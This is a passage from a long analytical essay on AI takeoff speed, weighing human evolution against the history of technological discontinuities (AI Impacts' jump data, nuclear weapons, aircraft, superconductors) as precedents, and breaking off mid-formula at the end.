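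Language models have made some progress on planning and reliability, because an agent cannot finish a day's programming without some of both. The panellists who thought that language models could not help solve a Millennium Prize Problem were wrong. LeCun can correctly point out that developers did not get these results by scaling alone, since they added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. But this makes his position hard to refute unless he specifies which additions would turn a language model into something else.

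Byrnes's old wording predicted a general slowdown that did not happen. His new wording rules out much less and is probably more accurate. A language model that created a new branch of mathematics and kept developing it for months, with no proof checker and no retraining, would contradict the new wording.

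## Human evolution as a precedent

Only one species has ever created a branch of mathematics, and by evolutionary standards it parted from its closest living relatives recently. Yudkowsky returned to this case repeatedly in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, because he thinks it shows what is possible when someone builds a mind. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago.
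2. The biological changes since then have been modest.
3. The difference in power over the world is vast.
4. AI development resembles this process, because developers also improve a learning system through a series of changes.
5. So at some point a modest change to an AI should bring a vast gain in what it can do.

Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. If impact rose in step with brain technology, he argued, there should be chimpanzees whose spaceships get 10 per cent of the way to the Moon.

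### A scaled-up primate brain

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Animals have had nervous systems for about half a billion years, so the two lineages have been separate for about 1.2 per cent of that time.

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 86 billion neurons for humans, 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. The human figure is popular but uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, which would be 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate.

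Larger brains tend to hold fewer neurons per gram, but the loss is much smaller in primates than in rodents. Brain mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about 40 times as heavy in a rodent but only 13 times as heavy in a primate. The human brain follows the primate rule. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) finds that its mass, cortical volume and share of neurons in the cortex are as expected for a primate with so many neurons, and that only the total number of neurons is remarkable. The developmental change that enlarged it also looks simple. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the brain's size mainly to fast foetal brain growth continuing into early infancy, which required altered activity in a few regulatory genes.

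The size of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, fits this account less well. It makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. If the whole neocortex tripled, the prefrontal part grew about 5.3-fold and the rest about 2.5-fold. But the prefrontal share is only about 10 per cent in small primates such as marmosets, so it was already rising with brain size before humans appeared, and the human figure may continue that trend.

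The biological premise holds in the sense that nobody has found a new kind of brain in humans. But a tripling of brain size may not count as modest, since a larger brain needs much more energy.

### Chimpanzees and toddlers on the same tests

If a bigger brain makes an animal better at everything, people should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from an Indonesian care centre. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to fetch something out of reach. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution,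 following a person's gaze, or working out what a person had tried and failed to do.

| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, but chimpanzees were better at using the stick and adding quantities together, while children were better at problems where they had to work out a cause before acting. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a specialised ability to learn from other people, which emerges early and lets them absorb everything else their group knows.

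The experiment is an imperfect guide to what a bigger brain provides. The children had already been talking for about a year, and the tester was a member of their own species. Later studies also raise doubts about how much the tests can detect. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like the apes. *The lemur baseline* found no significant difference on the social tasks among seven species ranging from tiny mouse lemurs to chimpanzees, and ravens match great apes on a similar set. A test that barely separates a mouse lemur from a chimpanzee may also miss much of what the extra human neurons do. The social result is more reliable, because the children scored far ahead of every other species on those tasks.

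### Knowledge that outlasts its inventor

An ability to learn from others could explain a sudden rise without a sudden change in the brain. Carl Shulman, who works on forecasting AI, described how in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Some primates fish for termites with sticks, and capuchin monkeys smash clams open with rocks. Companions may copy these tricks, but the animals don't actively teach them, so groups keep losing what they discover. Small human groups can lose skills too, as the people of Tasmania lost some of their fishing techniques when cut off from larger populations. Shulman thinks the great change came when our ancestors began to gain skills faster than they lost them. The skills then supported more people and made large brains more worth having.

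A simple model shows how abrupt such a change can be. Suppose a group's stock of knowledge, *K*, grows by a fraction *g* each generation through invention and shrinks by a fraction *l* through forgetting. After *t* generations,

*K(t) = K(0) · (1 + g − l)^t*

A species' stock of knowledge falls to less than 1 per cent of its original size after 500 generations if it shrinks by 1 per cent per generation, and becomes about 145 times larger if it grows by 1 per cent. A slow, steady improvement in teaching or memory could therefore move a species from losing knowledge to accumulating it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about self-improving AI by comparing it to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows if each produces 1.001.

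Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, notes that accurate copying also has increasing returns. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) copyings on average. That is 10 at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent.

How much this matters for AI depends on whether AI has a similar threshold ahead of it. Ngo told Yudkowsky that he had found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling until he looked at the details. Humans rose partly through a sharp cultural shift, he said, and that shift won't occur when people train AI. A language model learns from text that contains much of human culture, so it cannot go through a stage of having almost nothing to build on. But a group of AI systems would also cross a threshold if they could extend their own knowledge without people. Byrnes doubts that language models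 can do this for long.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans rose abruptly but argues that AI will not. He says evolution selected for offspring, and chimpanzees are nearly useless to an economy because nothing ever selected them to be useful. A process can steadily improve the trait it selects for while other abilities increase suddenly. He adds that natural selection cannot favor a trait because it will help distant descendants, and that it acts mostly on individuals, who gain very little by passing on what they know. AI developers look for usefulness at every stage, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise continuously.

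Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, defended this reply with an analogy. A physics student who has never studied abstract algebra takes it up to understand relativity and learns it very quickly. The student's ability in algebra jumps, but their ability in physics grows steadily because they were working on physics all along.

Christiano also put a limit on how far the human case should move anyone. Suppose that AI progress will in fact be smooth, and let *q* be the probability that evolution would still have produced an abrupt rise because it wasn't selecting for technology. If intelligence instead has a sharp threshold, the probability of an abrupt rise is at most 1. The abrupt rise is therefore at most 1/*q* times as probable with a threshold as without one, and this likelihood ratio is the most by which the human case can multiply the odds of a threshold. If *q* is a third, the odds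 can at most triple, so someone who began by giving a threshold a 20 per cent chance should end no higher than 43 per cent. If *q* is one in twenty, the same person could go as high as 83 per cent.

Yudkowsky thinks *q* deserves a low value, because people who explain away the few awkward cases they have usually turn out to be wrong. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could later build nuclear plants, which requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy together. Natural selection adds genes too slowly to have added many between the common ancestor and humans. He concludes that some small changes to a mind must open up many fields together, and that AI developers might come across one.

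This establishes that such changes exist, at least for a brain like a chimpanzee's, but not that an AI one step short of the change would be as useless as a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky allows that AI may take a different route. Today's training methods pick up shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees, so systems become competent in many fields before they have the depth he associates with humans. But he denies that this will keep anyone from finding the deeper kind of mind.

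### Whether developers would miss what evolution missed

Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. He was 50 per cent confident in the first and 30 per cent in the second.

He considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture:

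| Explanation | Ngo's credence that it matters most |
|---|---|
| Culture is of little use until an animal is already clever and sociable | 40% |
| Culture would have been useful, but evolution selected for it only weakly | 45% |
| Culture requires complicated abilities that are hard to evolve | 15% |

Only the weak-selection explanation helps Christiano much. Language, for example, is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners need some protection against lies, so the first animal with a talent for language might leave no more offspring than its neighbours. Ngo finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees real cultural skills. But he also points out, against the weak-selection explanation, that other cooperative behaviour that disadvantages the individual did evolve, probably by starting among relatives.

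The other two explanations suggest that abilities can arrive suddenly once their prerequisites are in place, no matter who or what is doing the selecting. Ngo tried to distinguish between these possibilities by imagining a breeder who keeps the monkeys that make the most progress towards a technological civilisation. He leans slightly towards thinking that their rise would be about as abrupt as ours. Shah expects it to be much smoother if the breeder can reward early signs of culture.

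On the second claim, Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees, and he thinks AI researchers could overlook something comparable. The field largely abandoned neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. A late discovery might also have a larger effect, because developers would have far more compute to use it with. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM, for example, grew with scale. Developers can also train only on what they can measure. If they train a system on easily scored tasks and hope that broader ability follows, that ability is a side effect, as technology was for evolution.

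Shah objected that Ngo had shown only that developers are imperfect, while the analogy requires that they not select for intelligence at all. Evolution wasn't selecting for a technological species, even imperfectly. I think Shah has the stronger argument about systems that companies already sell, since customers notice when a model gets smarter.

Another reader multiplied Ngo's probabilities for the two claims and got a 15 per cent chance that Christiano's reply is right, assuming that it needs both claims and that they are independent. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explained that the claims are hard to define, and that each further step into the details leaves him less sure that he is arguing about the right thing.

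### Scale or better algorithms

Shulman reads the brain record as support for continuity. In his view, humans arose when a primate evolved a larger brain and a longer childhood, much as a developer pays for a larger model and a longer training run. Other animals did not go as far because the disadvantages were too great. If a small mammal has a 50 per cent chance of dying every three months, only about one in a thousand of its young survive to 30 months, so a long education is worthless to nearly all of them. Developers face no such penalty, because ten times the training costs roughly ten times as much.

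Intelligence also brought early humans less benefit than one might think. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which might determine who survives a famine. Among people today, brain size correlates with cognitive ability at 0.25 to 0.3, and one standard deviation of brain size is about 10 per cent. Shulman calculates that doubling the brain's size, a change of about eight standard deviations, would raise ability by about two standard deviations while doubling the brain's energy use.

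Christiano extrapolated the human correlation between brain size and IQ down to the chimpanzee and got a gap of about four standard deviations, equivalent to a human IQ of 40. He took this to suggest that brain size, with modest adaptations for culture, might account for most of the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, and a damaged large brain differs from a healthy small one. The extrapolation also goes far below the brain sizes in the human data, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in IQ among people.

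Yudkowsky's main objection is that if more neurons reliably brought more intelligence, elephants or large dinosaurs should have evolved high intelligence before humans, since extra brain tissue would take a smaller share of their energy. He infers that they lacked algorithms good enough to make a larger brain worthwhile.

The elephant is a poor example. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. Shulman suspects that they control the trunk. The elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion neurons, while *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives roughly 16 billion for the human cortex.

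It is still unclear why elephants didn't evolve a bigger cortex. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman suggests that brains help an animal less if it has no hands, and guesses that the survival benefit is 4 to 10 times smaller. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and energy use rises with roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of weight. Its energy budget is therefore 12 to 16 times larger, which more than offsets the smaller benefit. Something else must have limited the elephant's cortex, perhaps the less compact neurons that most mammals have. Shulman admits that his explanations are "not fully satisfying" without more detailed evidence on genes and evolution.

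The two men disagreed less about biology than their conclusions suggest. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked Yudkowsky whether his view required a major new algorithm between chimpanzees and humans. He said it didn't, at least not in the way it required one between dinosaurs and early humans. Cotra then asked why he expected the corresponding discovery in AI to still be ahead. If the decisive change in brains came long before the abrupt rise, its counterpart in AI might be neural networks, or the training method for them that spread in the 1980s. One reader suggested on Yudkowsky's behalf that primate brains became easier to scale in several steps, and that a later step on the human line supplied the core of general intelligence. The brain evidence is consistent with this but doesn't favour it over simple growth in brain size.

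*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that evolution found similar solutions in many distantly related lineages over hundreds of millions of years, so a dramatically better design is unlikely to exist. This is a reason to doubt that AI will leap far beyond the brain's efficiency, but it gives little reason to doubt a leap from today's AI to the brain's level.

### Years, generations and selection

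The human rise looks sudden on some axes and slow on others.

| Horizontal axis | From the common ancestor to humans |
|---|---|
| Years | 6 million out of about 500 million with nervous systems |
| Generations | About 240,000, at 25 years each |
| Number of neurons | A threefold increase |
| Selection for technological ability | Unknown |

The human brain tripled in size over 240,000 generations, an average increase of about 0.0005 per cent per generation, which is far too little for any parent to notice in a child. But on a graph of the whole history of nervous systems, measured in years, that growth takes up only the last hundredth.

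When people convert the evolutionary timescale to AI, the result depends on the starting point they choose. AI research is about 70 years old, and 1.2 per cent of that is ten months. If the relevant period is the last 10,000 years, in which people went from the first farms to computers, the same conversion gives half a day. Yudkowsky spoke of a month, or possibly an hour, between AI that is mediocre at improving itself and AI that is great at it. There is no reason to think that the share of elapsed time would be the same in both processes.

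Neuron counts give a more natural conversion, because AI developers also buy scale. Compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, so a threefold increase, matching the one in neurons, takes about nine months. If a childhood 1.5 times as long counts as extra training, the total increase is 4.5-fold and takes a little over a year. So even if humans are only scaled-up primates, as Shulman believes, AI could cover the equivalent distance quickly. Developers would see it happening, which fits Christiano's view, but governments might not have time to respond.

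Christiano's argument relies on selection for technological ability, and fossils cannot show how strong that selection was. Cotra thought weak or moderate selection for intelligence, acting mainly on brain size over a few million years, would fit the fossil record well. Yudkowsky found it strange that so many species would have gained so little from being smarter. Neither Cotra nor Yudkowsky supported their view with a calculation.

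Yudkowsky and Christiano, both judging in hindsight, also disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted the rise of humans. Yudkowsky thinks that a forecaster who expected smooth progress would have dismissed early humans even 20,000 years ago, when they could still eat only what their surroundings provided. Christiano replied that brains had been growing unusually fast for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for hundreds of thousands, so anyone who looked at the right graph could have seen the trend.

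### Where the disagreement lies

The camps agree about when humans and chimpanzees split and how much the two differ in power, and they nearly agree about the brain. They mostly dispute whether AI development resembles evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues against the resemblance, and specifically against the claim that training will create an inner learner that outpaces the training itself, as human learning outpaced natural selection. One clear difference is that an animal's knowledge dies with it unless others have copied it, while developers can keep training the same weights.

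Language models have so far behaved more as Christiano expected. They lack some human abilities but can do a day's programming, whereas chimpanzees, which also have some human abilities, are of almost no use to an employer. Companies chose tasks that people would pay for and trained models to do them, but nobody has trained chimpanzees in this way.

Christiano's reply is less reassuring about the kind of AI that Byrnes expects. If early versions of a brain-like algorithm do nothing that language models cannot already do, few companies will select them for usefulness. Their progress towards general intelligence could then go unrewarded for years, as culture did among apes. Christiano himself says that big jumps happen mostly in areas where few people work, though he adds that those areas usually matter little.

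## Ordinary technology as a precedent, and how to choose between precedents

Christiano's remark that big jumps happen mostly where few people work is a generalisation about the history of technology, and the continuity camp takes its main precedent from that history. It underlies the argument of his *Takeoff speeds*, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than a good one.
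2. Many people work on valuable problems, so somebody builds the worse version first.
3. The worse version is nearly as useful as the good one.
4. So valuable technologies improve in small steps, and systems nearly as capable and useful as AGI will come before AGI.

The third premise is the weakest. Early cars were poor, few people paid attention to them, and horses stayed in use until cars became good enough to replace them. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, agrees that the first AGI will be poor compared with later ones, but points out that it could still be far better than the AI just before it.

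The second premise concerns competition. Christiano thinks that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work and, a little less confidently, that bigger rewards attract more people, so a large industry should have few powerful ideas left that take little work to find. Yudkowsky replies that core research teams often gain little from growing past 50 people, and that some inventions have no predecessor that could do much of the same job. He thinks the people on one AI project could know an important fact that everyone else has missed, which the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret.

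### AI Impacts' search for jumps

AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies depart sharply from their trends. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, its researchers gathered about ninety suggested cases from Facebook, Quora, a bounty on their website and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. They investigated cases for which they could find data and chose one or more measures for each, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day.

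For each new data point, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years early the new value had arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years, but it took 5, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

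AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and there were 88 such jumps in all. Only ten events produced a large, robust jump.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
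| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
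| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these were extreme on one measure and unimpressive on others. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never filled its holds and ran at a loss. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its payload was small and it could hit nothing smaller than a city. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

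The wider data show the same pattern. The 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had no large jumps. This favours the continuity camp, since companies sell AI for how well it does its job.

A second group of jumps came from thresholds. An aircraft cannot set a record for crossing the Atlantic until it can fly all the way across, and a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass. These cases favour Yudkowsky, who thinks AI also has thresholds.

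Fifteen of the 38 trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, one of the changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the image recognition trend, though that trend covered only the two years before it.

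### How representative the trends are

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its finding that 32 per cent of them had a large, robust one is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories and judging each from a quick reading. He found a plausible jump in 19, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. He counted 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

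A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, were broad enough to contain many technologies, so a jump in at least one was likely. Of the eight cases that both studies covered, Sempere had called seven big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. Reducing his 24 per cent in the same proportion gives about 10 per cent. Sempere made a similar correction and settled on roughly the same figure.

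These are the chances that a technology will jump at some point in its history. Shah pointed out that takeoff concerns a jump at one particular point, around human level, which is less likely. The estimate differs greatly depending on whether jumps are averaged over years or over progress. According to Grace, large robust jumps had about a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in a given trend each year, but they accounted for 14 per cent of total progress.

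Suppose that a measure rises by one unit a year for 600 years and then by 100 units in a single year. A randomly chosen year has about a 1 in 600 chance of containing the jump, but a randomly chosen level has a 1 in 7 chance of falling within it. Human-level AI is a level, so the 14 per cent is the better starting point. That figure is probably still too high, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts saw no convincing argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies. After the study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

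The study provides little evidence about jumps as small as Greenblatt's two years of progress, because AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years. A technology could therefore make several jumps that Greenblatt would count and still look smooth in the study. The study's threshold for a large jump, 100 years of progress, is longer than the whole history of AI research.

Hindsight can also make progress look smoother than it was for the people it affected. One critic asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs.

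### The Wright brothers

Both camps cite the first aeroplane as support for their view. The continuity camp says the Wright Flyer of 1903 was a crude prototype that flew a few hundred feet and was useful to almost nobody, and that others spent years making aircraft practical. Christiano thinks so few people were working on flight because it was worth so little at first.

In the other version, the Wright brothers knew something their competitors didn't. Their early gliders produced much less lift than their predecessors' published work had led them to expect, so they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing designs and corrected the errors. Sempere counted the result as a big jump.

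Whether the Wright Flyer was a jump depends on the measure. With it, a person could make a controlled, powered flight for the first time. But the airspeed record rose from 1903 to 1976 with only one jump of more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, in 1956. The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped by 351 years of progress, but in 1919, sixteen years after the Flyer.

Grace attributes the delay to the short range of early aircraft. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners did not average until about 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have beaten the trend for ships by only six years. Aircraft then got faster every year without affecting the Atlantic record. The first one able to cross was about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of progress showed up in the record at once.

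Anyone who followed the range and speed of aircraft could have seen this jump coming. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile must travel at enormous speed to reach another continent, so the speed record was certain to jump if rockets improved faster than aircraft and reached that range. Similarly, an AI that can do nine-tenths of a researcher's job may barely change the pace of research, while one that can do all of it may change the pace abruptly. Ordinary technology offers precedents both for such a jump and for forecasters predicting it by watching the right component.

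Soares uses the aeroplane to sum up the dispute. In the world Christiano expects, AlexNet was AI's Wright Flyer, and developers are now doing the kind of slow work that turned the first aeroplanes into airliners. In the world Yudkowsky expects, AI has not yet had its Wright Flyer.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Chemical explosives had doubled in power twice in a thousand years, and nuclear weapons added about eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' own fit gives about 7,000 years. If the earlier trend were a straight line, the same jump would equal about three million years of progress. Even in the clearest case, the size of the jump in years depends heavily on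 the curve fitted to the earlier trend.

The jump disappears if we compare cost instead. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, though its evidence is weak.

Grace lists four things that might explain the jump: a newly discovered physical process, a sudden and enormous budget (about $23 billion in 2018 dollars), physicists understanding the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort, and the critical mass. AI matches some of these better than others, and the new process is the most disputed. Companies already spend heavily on AI, and people have imagined human-level AI for decades, but they might still be late to recognize the method that produces it. Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to a critical mass.

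Bensinger imagined an alien who tells people in 1800 that new physics will one day produce a bomb able to level a city. He argued that someone who wants to know whether the same bomb could also destroy the Earth should think about physics, and that the history of boats and buildings is almost no help. He takes the same view of AGI. Just as a customer already in a bookshop doesn't worry that most shops don't sell books, someone thinking about general intelligence needn't worry that most technologies haven't taken over the world, because general intelligence already has once.

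Shah was willing to start from history and then adjust. If one technology in 20 had made a comparable leap, he would give the alien's bomb about a 5 per cent chance, and he would raise that figure if he learned that the bomb used entirely new physics. He starts at about 5 per cent for AI too, but sees nothing in AI comparable to new physics, because he does not think the human brain and today's neural networks are different kinds of thing. Byrnes thinks they are, and history cannot settle that question, which depends on how brains and language models learn.

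### Discoveries that came late

Byrnes compared his missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which comes from mathematics, but technology has smaller examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier. Sempere thinks people could have built the bicycle's forerunner, the dandy horse, long before they did. It was a wooden frame with two wheels that the rider pushed along with their feet.

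Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a closer match. Researchers discovered them in 1911 and took 75 years to raise the highest working temperature from 4.2 to about 30 kelvin. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out anything much higher. The material that reached about 30 kelvin in 1986 came from an unexpected class, ceramics containing oxygen. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

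As Byrnes would expect, the decisive idea came from outside the approach most people were pursuing, and progress was very fast once someone had found it. But a worse version did come first. The 1986 ceramic was only 26 years ahead of trend, while its successor was 140 years ahead, so anyone who recognised the importance of the first had about a year's warning of the larger jump. A jump in one property can also change the economy very little, as it did here, because superconductors that still need extreme cooling are hard to use.

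AI Impacts' method may miss some jumps caused by late discoveries. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the method subtracts the years that passed and records no jump. For people who have to deal with the result, the sudden arrival may matter more than the delay.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known recent case for comparing AI with ordinary technology in an April 2025 essay. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they restate their thesis that a long chain of causes separates a more capable AI from any effect on society. They argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, which gives people many chances to shape the outcome.

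*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users learn how to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed more than two decades of cautious road testing, whereas AlphaZero learnt board games in hours by playing against itself.

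In 2024, according to the essay, 40 per cent of American adults had tried generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. O'Reilly cites later figures from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said that before GPT-5 began choosing models automatically, 7 per cent of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1 per cent of its free users used the more capable reasoning models on a given day.

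AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. It cites surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These surveys count users and give little evidence of how much their work changed.

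The reply's better argument is that the *AI 2027* scenario needs only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI. AI companies know the technology, face little regulation and can use a new model the day they finish it. The reply also argues that self-driving cars have taken two decades because today's AI needs much more practice than a teenager to learn to drive, which could change.

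The two sides therefore disagree about where AI will improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and practical use. If they are right, even AI that does AI research will have to wait for feedback from practical use. They say that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system.

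Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is compatible with a sudden jump in capabilities, though it is often treated as the opposite. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and write that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their thesis. *AI 2027*, meanwhile, says that its model contains no discontinuities. So "ordinary technology" supplies two separate predictions, that performance improves in small steps and that effects spread slowly, and either could be true of AI without the other. Christiano accepts the first and rejects the second, at least as Narayanan and Kapoor mean it, since he expects the economy to double within a few years.

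*AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. It argues that the impacts may be gradual only at first.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of a new one. Every event belongs to many such sets, which can lead to different estimates, and philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. AI is a technology, a kind of software and possibly a new kind of mind. Forecasters who class it as a technology should expect sudden jumps to be rare, while those who class it as a new kind of mind have only one precedent, human intelligence, which rose abruptly.

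Shah explained his use of base rates with the example of a stranger, Alice, who might have a fake skeleton hidden in her house. Most people would think this unlikely, because few people own one. They would think it a little more likely if she loves Halloween, and much more likely if she runs a haunted house every year. The reference class gives a starting estimate, and details change it. Bensinger doesn't dispute this procedure, but he thinks the details matter so much for general intelligence that the starting estimate hardly counts.

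Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, raised a difficulty for that view. If a plausible story about mechanism is enough to give a sudden AI takeoff more than a 5 per cent chance, he did not see how to avoid giving the same chance to countless start-ups with plausible stories about revolutionising their industries. Few ambitious start-ups have come close to doing so.

Yudkowsky has the opposite complaint, that the continuity camp applies its rule selectively. He argued that if ability came in steady gradations, Apple could have hired somebody 90 per cent as good as Steve Jobs, and it apparently could not. Christiano answered that he expects each field to resemble its own past, and that technologies have mostly improved gradually while people have always varied a great deal in ability. Shulman added that a person like Jobs is about what one would expect at the far end of the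 measured distributions of ability and income.

Ngo thinks past technologies can be informative about AI even if intelligence has nothing in common with bridges. They show how rarely people have great flashes of insight, and whether people tend to exaggerate how different a new technology is. This evidence is about inventors and forecasters, who are still human in the case of AI.

### Scoring AI on four features

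One way to choose between these precedents is to identify which features made evolution abrupt and ordinary technology mostly smooth, then check which of those features AI has.

| Feature | Human evolution | Ordinary technology | Language models | A brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight of the designer | None | Engineers aim at a goal and copy what works | Partial: developers have goals but often cannot predict a new model's abilities | Partial |
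| Number of competing developers | None aiming at technology | Many, if the product is valuable | Several very large companies and many smaller ones | Few, until it does something impressive |
| What is being optimised | Offspring | Usefulness to buyers | Mostly usefulness to buyers | Researchers' idea of intelligence, with few buyers to correct it |
| Whether the product can do research | Yes | No, though it may help | Increasingly | Yes, once it works |

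Language models resemble ordinary technology in who develops them and what those developers optimise, but they resemble humans, the product of evolution, in being able to do research. They fall in between on foresight. If each feature counts equally and a partial match scores half, then as a precedent evolution gets a weight of 1.5 out of 4, or 37.5 per cent. The brain-like algorithm gets about 3 out of 4. Both scores are judgements, and someone who thinks research ability matters more than everything else would give evolution a much higher weight.

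A forecaster can then combine the two classes. If *w* is the weight on evolution, and *E* and *T* are the chances of a jump in each class,

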